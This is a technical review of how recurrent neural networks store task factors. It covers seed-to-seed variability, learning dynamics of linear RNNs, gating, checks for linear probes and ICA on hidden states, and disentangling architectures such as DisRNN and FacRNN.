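Fewer dynamics can solve a harder task, which may explain the first row. Networks that barely change their initial features rely on the random features set by the seed, so their dynamics differ more between seeds. The effect of size depends on holding feature learning constant, because in a standard network more units usually mean less feature learning, which can increase the differences between seeds.

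The weight measure exaggerates differences because it allows for reordering the units but not for flipping their signs, which also leaves a tanh network's function unchanged. If we flip the signs of a random half of the units, the new recurrent matrix is about as far from the old one as an unrelated matrix of the same size, unless some reordering brings them closer. Part of the rise in weight spread on harder tasks may therefore come from larger weights.

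In an appendix, Huang and colleagues report the measure most relevant to reading factors. It finds the linear combinations of units in two networks that correlate most strongly, so it mostly ignores linear differences between their hidden states. The spread on this measure did not consistently follow the four factors, so a harder task or a larger network can make the dynamics more alike without making the hidden states more alike up to a linear map. Because they did not fit probes for the task variables, it remains unclear how much the differences would affect an analyst.

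They tested gated networks in only one preliminary experiment, training GRUs to generate one, two or three sine waves. As in the tanh networks, more waves reduced the spread in dynamics and increased the spread in weights.

### Good solutions that training rarely finds

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that standard training reaches only some of the possible solutions. It trains a series of networks on one task, penalizing each new network if a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solve the task but encode its variables more nonlinearly. They also tend to keep information in directions that change over time, rather than in stable states. Some do better than ordinary networks on difficult new conditions. At least in these tasks, networks can perform well without the simpler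 code, which they tend to learn because of how they are usually trained.

A linear network can also change its code over time. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that if only the final output counts, the hidden state may flip its sign at every step. If a unit holds s at even steps and −s at odd ones, a probe fitted at any single step recovers s perfectly, but one fitted on all steps together has an R² of zero.

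Ordinary training sometimes produces similar variety. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds several internal structures for the same task and loss, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism on many runs. It also cites a working-memory task in which some networks store an item as a level of activity and others as the phase of an oscillation, depending on the initial weights and training settings.

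### What a linear recurrent network learns first

To explain why training reaches some solutions rather than others, we need to follow the weights as they change. Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks* for a linear network that produces one output after T steps. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated across dimensions and steps, that the target depends on the same input directions at every step (only the strengths change), and that the initial weights are already aligned with these directions.

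The problem then splits into a separate one for each direction, with three numbers to learn: an input weight a, a recurrent weight b and an output weight c. Let sᵢ be the correlation between the target and the input at step i. That input passes through the recurrent weight T − i times, so it reaches the output with weight c·b^(T−i)·a. The loss for this direction is

E = ½ Σᵢ eᵢ², where eᵢ = sᵢ − c·b^(T−i)·a.

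Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at these rates, apart from a constant:

- a changes at the rate c Σᵢ b^(T−i) eᵢ
- c changes at the rate a Σᵢ b^(T−i) eᵢ
- b changes at the rate ac Σᵢ (T−i) b^(T−i−1) eᵢ

If a and c start out small, the network's output is close to zero and eᵢ is almost equal to sᵢ. Each of a and c then grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially at the rate

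S = Σᵢ b^(T−i) sᵢ.

Meanwhile b barely moves, because its rate contains the product of two small numbers. The direction with the largest S is learned first. With five steps, the growth rates are:

| What the target correlates with | S if b starts at 0.5 | S if b starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Last input, strength 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First input, strength 1 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| First input, strength 10 | 0.63 | 6.56 |
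| All five inputs, strength 1 | 1.94 | 4.10 |

The recurrent network therefore learns strong and recent correlations first, as long as b starts below 1, whereas only strength matters in a feedforward linear network. At b = 0.5, the first input's direction grows sixteen times more slowly than the last input's, even if both matter equally for the target. A probe may fail early in training because the network has not yet learned the factor. The arrangement of factors can also change during training, as in the transformers that began with separate beliefs and mixed them later.

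The network never learns some components. It applies the same recurrent weight, b, at every past step, so it can't use the first and last inputs while ignoring those in between. Proca and colleagues show that if the correlation with the first input is weak enough compared with the correlation with the last, b goes to nearly zero and the network ignores the first input. As the correlation with the first input grows, the solution jumps to one that uses memory.

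### Why seeds of a linear network differ by a rotation

The output depends only on the product ac, so the loss does not determine how strongly a factor enters the hidden state. Training can narrow this ambiguity. Under the same equations, a·da/dt = c·dc/dt, so a² − c² stays constant during training, and a network that starts with small weights ends with a and c of nearly equal size.

Under the alignment assumption, different task directions also occupy orthogonal directions of the hidden state, and the initial weights determine which ones. Two seeds that learn the same values of a, b and c then differ only by a rotation or reflection, whereas the loss alone would allow them to differ by any invertible matrix. This restriction may help explain why trained networks often store factors in nearly orthogonal directions. The theory assumes alignment instead of deriving it, and Proca and colleagues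 justify the assumption with earlier work in which networks with small initial weights became aligned early in training.

Some of the other assumptions can be relaxed. When Proca and colleagues trained linear networks to add or average noisy inputs, without whitening the data or aligning the weights, the recurrent weights still approached the predicted value of 1. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to inputs that are correlated over time. The correlation affects the updates only through the network's current output, which is close to zero while the weights are small, so S still gives the initial growth rate.

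The result of training depends more on the random seed when the initial weights are larger. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) trained nonlinear networks on three tasks. Networks that started with no recurrent weights reached effectively low-rank solutions. Stronger random initial recurrent weights changed the path of learning and sped it up, but learning slowed again when the weights were strong enough to make the activity chaotic.

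### Is there a comparable result for gated networks?

No one seems to have solved for the learning path of a GRU or an LSTM in this way. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) analyses how gates shape a network's activity, but not how its weights change during training.

The closest results concern the size of the gradient. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows that gates scale the gradients passed back through time, which gives each unit its own effective learning rate. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) derives these rates for each unit and delay in GRUs and LSTMs. In a GRU, the main factor is the product of the fractions of its previous state that a unit keeps at each step. Over 20 steps, this product is 0.12 if the update gate stays at 0.1, but about one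 in a million if it stays at 0.5.

This product has the same role as b^(T−i) in the linear theory, so units whose gates start nearly closed should learn from distant inputs sooner. Which units these are may depend on the seed. But the gates change during training and vary with the input, and the derivation leaves out the units' effects on one another. It therefore gives a learning rate for a network in a particular state but doesn't predict which factors the network learns first or how it will arrange them. Proca and colleagues suggest gated versions of linear networks as a possible route to a nonlinear theory.

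### Which differences matter to someone reading factors?

Whether gradient descent reaches the solutions the theorems describe depends on how the analyst reads the hidden state. The table is based on the assumption that a network trained from one seed stores two independent, non-Gaussian factors in separate units, and it shows what changes if a network trained from another seed stores them differently.

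| Difference in the second seed | New linear probe | Inspecting single units | Linear ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units reordered or signs flipped | No effect | Only the labels change | No effect |
| Hidden state rotated | No effect | Units now mix factors | No effect |
| Hidden state skewed | Amplifies noise | Units now mix factors | Amplifies noise |
| Each factor distorted separately, such as s³ for s | Loses some accuracy | Each unit still has one factor | Finds the distorted factors |
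| Factors combined nonlinearly, as in the product code | Can fail completely | Units may mix factors | Can return the wrong factors |
| Code changes from step to step | Needs fitting at each step | A unit's meaning may change | Needs fitting at each step |

A rotation is therefore a serious problem for interpreting single units, but it is harmless if one fits a new probe. Distorting each factor separately is usually a mild problem. If s is uniform around zero and the hidden state contains s³, a linear probe for s still reaches an R² of 0.84, and a curve fitted to the same direction recovers s exactly. Combining factors nonlinearly, as the product code does, is much worse.

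Reusing a probe from another seed is risky even when the two seeds' hidden states differ only by a rotation. If the rotation is 45 degrees, the first seed's probe for s₁ has an R² of 0.41 on the second seed's hidden state, whereas a new probe trained on that state would have an R² of 1.

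## How can the assumptions be checked on a trained network, or built into one?

A new probe can read a rotated hidden state, but fitting it requires labels for the factors. Without those labels, an analyst can try to recover the factors with ICA. Training on prediction or classification makes the factors linear in the part of the hidden state that the readout uses, as Zhou and Klindt prove for classifiers with enough units. ICA then undoes the remaining linear mixing.

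A real network may break the assumptions behind either step, and ICA gives no warning, because it returns components for any data. The analyst therefore has to check the assumptions separately. The hidden states should come from the same step of many sequences, and the analyst should first project them onto the directions that the readout uses. (This deletes anything the network is storing for a later output, so it is worth repeating the checks on the full state.)

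### How many dimensions does the state fill?

Principal component analysis gives the variance of the hidden state along each principal direction. One can count the directions needed to reach, say, 95% of the total variance, or compute the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, but variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2, so the ratio can miss a factor that the network represents weakly.

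Gated networks sometimes use very few dimensions. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes an LSTM with 64 units that models a material under load. Two directions accounted for about 88% of the variance, and four accounted for 95%.

If the state fills fewer dimensions than there are factors, the network has dropped some factors or packed several into the same directions, as the small GRUs did with their tokens. Ordinary ICA can't separate factors packed this way. If the state fills more dimensions than there are factors, the list of factors may be incomplete or the code may be curved. In the noisy evidence task of Vafidis and colleagues, a simple recurrent network had to estimate only two coordinates, but the three leading directions of its activity held only about 85% of the variance. If an analyst kept more than two directions, ICA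 would return components that are not factors of the task.

### Is the state linear in the factors and in nothing else?

An analyst who has labels for at least a few factors can fit a linear probe on some combinations of those factors and test it on others, as with the held-out quadrant in the evidence task. If the probe fails, the network has lost the factor or mixed it nonlinearly, and linear ICA can't recover it in either case.

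A good score is weaker evidence than it seems. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the inputs from a wide enough network with random weights. In a simulation, they passed two factors through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small ReLU network. They measured the usual probe score, which they call forward R², and a reverse R², the share of the hidden state's variance that a linear function of the factors predicts. With 1,024 units, the scores were:

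| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 1 | About 0.2 |
| Trained to report the factors | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The reverse score matters for ICA because in the model x = As, the sources account for all of x. If three units hold s₁, s₂ and their product, as in the earlier example that ICA could not resolve, the forward R² is 1 for both factors but the reverse R² is 2/3.

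Pretrained image models score much lower on the reverse measure. From the features of one such model, DINOv3, a linear probe recovered the positions of six objects in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88, yet the positions explained only 18% of the features' variance. The rest of the variance may still fit the linear model, because the objects' colours and facing directions also varied, and ICA can treat these as further sources if they are independent of the positions and mix linearly. If the rest is curvature, the linear model is wrong. The reverse score can be low in either case, so an analyst who gets a low value has to find out what else the state contains, including factors nobody measured.

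### Are the factors non-Gaussian and independent?

A unit that mixes many factors looks more Gaussian than the factors themselves. If it mixes ten independent uniform factors equally, its excess kurtosis is −0.12, compared with −1.2 for each factor. Testing single units for non-Gaussianity can therefore be misleading, and it is better to test the components that ICA returns.

For a task with a known set-up, one can also estimate in advance how non-Gaussian the components should be. Vafidis and colleagues did not do this for the evidence task, and the following calculation is not theirs, but it uses their numbers. Each coordinate is uniform with a variance of 1/12, and the Gaussian noise in the average of t observations has a variance of 0.04/t. The noise increases the variance of the estimate but adds nothing to its fourth cumulant, which is the excess kurtosis multiplied by the squared variance.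 The excess kurtosis of the estimate is therefore

−1.2 × [(1/12) / (1/12 + 0.04/t)]².

| Observations | Noise variance | Excess kurtosis on the correct axes | Excess kurtosis at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | −0.55 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 0.008 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 0.002 | −1.14 | −0.57 |
| No noise | 0 | −1.20 | −0.60 |

If the hidden state is linear in the estimate, ICA should work better on late states, because the difference between the right axes and the worst ones grows from 0.27 to 0.57. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because a network could learn that the coordinates never leave the interval and pull extreme estimates back inside, which would make even the early estimates less Gaussian.

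Pooling hidden states from early and late time steps would be a mistake. Vafidis and colleagues show that the hidden state starts each trial near the centre of its range and moves outwards as evidence arrives. Both coordinates are therefore small at early steps and larger at late ones, which makes them dependent in the pooled data, as two units behind a shared gate are.

After unmixing, the analyst should check whether the components are independent. Correlations between their squares reveal many problems, but in the shared-gate example the squares were uncorrelated at a wrong rotation, so a more general measure such as mutual information is safer. If the components remain dependent, either the factors are dependent or the mixing is nonlinear. If the factors are dependent, the analyst may still be able to separate groups of them. Independent components don't prove that ICA has recovered the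 factors, since it accepts the product code.

### Does ICA find the same components again?

In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) applied ICA to the language model Llama 3. They sampled text from the model to collect 250,000 words, put each word into a short prompt and recorded a hidden state of 4,096 or 8,192 numbers. They reduced the states to 512 or 1,024 dimensions and ran FastICA, a standard algorithm that searches for the most non-Gaussian directions. Many components had a recognizable meaning. More than 20 corresponded to particular languages, and more than 15 to geographical categories such as rivers or cities.

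They also mention two weaknesses of the method. The algorithm starts at random, so each run gives a slightly different result. It also returns as many components as the user requests, so some contain only noise if there are fewer real sources. They found similar components in models of different sizes, but reported no formal test of stability.

A simple test is to run ICA from many random starts and on different subsets of the sequences, then match the components by their correlations. Components that change between starts may be noise, or may come from nearly Gaussian factors that ICA can't separate. Components that change between subsets suggest too little data. Stable components can still be wrong, because every run may contain the same error.

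The next step is to compare networks trained from different seeds, using the same input sequences for each. If the components are stable within each network but differ between networks, the networks have probably learned different codes. Zhou and Klindt made a related comparison between single units in four vision networks. In all twelve pairings, the units that were easier to interpret tended to have closer matches in the other network. The pattern was weaker in language models. These results support using agreement between networks as evidence, although two networks can share a mixture of factors.

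### Does the network use the component?

The last check is to change one component and let the network continue. If W is the unmixing matrix, the analyst should add a multiple of a column of W⁻¹ to the hidden state, which changes only the corresponding component. Adding a row of W would usually change other components too. The component's new value should stay within the range seen in the data. If the component is a factor that the network uses, changing it should affect the network's later outputs in the same way as changing that factor in the input.

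If changing a component does not affect the outputs, the network may not use that component, or may hold another copy of the factor elsewhere. If the outputs change in a way that no single factor explains, the component is probably a mixture of factors. Checking several later time steps is useful because a change that looks right at first may go wrong.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) illustrates this last problem. Its models learned from currents and voltages generated by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how a nerve cell fires. The learned state and the voltage together predicted a hidden variable of the equations with an R² above 0.99. But the learned rule for how the state changed over time agreed poorly with the equations. A component may therefore track a factor almost perfectly even though the model has not learned how that factor changes over time.

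No one seems to have published this intervention test for an ICA component of a recurrent network. No study seems to have applied ICA to the hidden states of an LSTM or a GRU either, so the two-step reading is untested on the networks that matter most here.

### Unmixing by sparsity instead of independence

Independence is a poor assumption for many concepts in language. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose an alternative that allows concepts to depend on each other in any way. In their model, discrete concepts such as tense or sentiment generate both a text and its next token. Under three conditions, the final hidden state h of a next-token predictor is approximately

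h ≈ Aℓ + b,

where ℓ lists the log-probability of every value of every concept, given the text so far.

The readout weights must be varied enough, as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem, and the text must almost determine the concepts. Finally, the probabilities of the concepts must hardly change when one next token replaces another. This condition becomes stricter as the text determines the concepts more exactly, until a token can reveal almost nothing about them. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by noting that each token usually relates to only a few concepts. But a network that is trained to predict tokens can learn concepts only if the tokens depend on them, so the approximation may be rough in practice.

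There can be more concepts than hidden units, so A may have no inverse. The method assumes instead that few concept values are likely at once. Log-probabilities are near 0 for almost certain values and large and negative for unlikely ones. A standard sparse autoencoder would push most features towards 0, which here would mean that most values are almost certain. Liu and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute for the exponential function to turn the log-probabilities into something like probabilities, then encourage sparsity in the result.

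They tested the method on five language models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. To score it, they trained a supervised estimate of each concept's log-probability on pairs of texts that differ in that concept. The best version's features had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 with these estimates, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because the supervised estimates come from the same theory. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all eight tests with shifted data.

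The theorem assumes a softmax readout but no particular architecture, so it might apply to a GRU trained on text. However, it predicts that log-probabilities are linear in the hidden state, and in the earlier experiments on beliefs the probabilities themselves were linear. Both can hold only approximately, and only over a narrow range of probabilities.

### A noisy channel for every variable

Another approach is to design a network that separates factors during training. *DSReg* (2026) does this for non-recurrent encoders trained to predict one observation's embedding from another's. Such training can recover the factors up to a linear map, and *DSReg* presents a method, with a proof, meant to recover each factor individually.

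*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the disentangled RNN, or DisRNN, which has only five hidden variables. As in a GRU, each variable's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate, but a separate small network computes the weight and the candidate for each variable.

Every variable, and every input to these small networks, passes through an information bottleneck. The bottleneck replaces a value v with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean mv and standard deviation σ. The network learns m and σ. The training loss penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If m = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but the output is noise that carries no information about v. If v = 1, m = 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.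 The network therefore learns to pass on a value only if the information improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Miller and colleagues first trained the network to imitate an artificial agent that repeatedly chooses left or right and sometimes receives a reward. The agent keeps a running average of the rewards for each side and updates only the average for the side it has just chosen. After training, two of the five variables had open channels, and their values and update rules closely matched those of the agent's two averages.

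The design of the bottlenecks suggests why the network did not learn a rotated code. Let Q_L and Q_R be the two averages. With the agent's learning rate, a left choice with reward r changes Q_L to 0.7Q_L + 0.3r and leaves Q_R unchanged. If the network stored the sum a = Q_L + Q_R and the difference d = Q_L − Q_R instead, the new sum would be 0.85a − 0.15d + 0.3r. Updating the sum would require the difference as an input, and the extra open channel would increase the penalty. The penalty therefore favours axes along which the variables can be updated separately.

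The hidden variables do not have to be independent. In another test, the agent tracked its average reward and used it to update a preference for left or right. The DisRNN recovered both variables and the influence of one on the other.

Miller and colleagues then fitted the network to the choices of 20 rats. With a weak penalty, it predicted the choices about as well as an LSTM and slightly better than the best hand-designed model. But the data alone did not determine how many factors to report, because the number of variables the network used depended on the penalty. For one rat, it used one variable with a strong penalty, two with a medium penalty and three with a weaker penalty. The strong penalty merged reward-seeking and a tendency to repeat choices into a single variable.

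The main text of Miller and colleagues' paper contains no identifiability theorem, and they state that the recovered model is not guaranteed to match the brain's mechanism. They suggest setting one variable to zero on some trials to predict the effect of silencing the corresponding brain activity. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the network to a more complex task that people perform.

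### A penalty on dependence between groups

The factored recurrent neural network, or FacRNN, models recordings of many neurons through a few latent variables. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first called it DisRNN in *A Disentangled Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Neural Connectivity and Dynamics*, but it is unrelated to Miller's network of the same name. They renamed it in the version for the 2026 ICML conference, *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*.

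An ordinary low-rank network reconstructs the recordings equally well after any invertible matrix has mixed its latent variables, provided the other weights change to match. FacRNN divides the variables z into groups z₁ to z_G and adds a penalty to the loss:

β · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_G)).

Here q is the distribution of the latent variables over the recording, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the groups are independent of each other, as independent subspace analysis assumes.

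Li and colleagues tested FacRNN on simulated recordings of 20 neurons with two independent sources, each a chaotic system with three variables. All the methods reconstructed the recordings about equally well, with an R² of about 0.85, but FacRNN recovered the two sources best. In the closest existing test of the two-step reading, the researchers also trained an ordinary low-rank network and then applied ICA to its latent variables. The resulting components were less independent than the variables of a FacRNN trained to make all six independent.

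The paper concludes that unmixing after training is ineffective. Its comparison favours building independence into training, but ICA assumes independent sources, and the true sources were two groups of three dependent variables. A fairer test would apply independent subspace analysis to the trained network. The networks also had no gates, so the result is weak evidence about GRUs.

In recordings from a monkey reaching towards eight targets, the researchers compared the groups of latent variables with the horizontal and vertical positions of the hand. Two groups of two variables each reached an average R² of about 0.8. Two groups of one variable each reached 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary low-rank networks of the same size. The match was best for the horizontal and vertical axes and much worse for axes turned by 45 degrees. The layout of the targets can't explain this difference,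 because eight evenly spaced targets look the same after a 45-degree turn.

However, the two hand coordinates are not independent. For example, when the hand moves straight to the right, its vertical position stays near zero. A network with fully independent groups could not represent each coordinate exactly in its own group, so the good match may depend on the penalty being only one part of the loss.

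Li and colleagues give no identifiability theorem in the main text. With a linear decoder, the model resembles independent subspace analysis, which has some guarantees. They also tried nonlinear encoders and decoders. In that case, a zero penalty would not be enough to identify the factors, because nonlinear maps can produce independent outputs from almost any data. The network's dynamics might rule out some of the false solutions, but that would need a separate proof.
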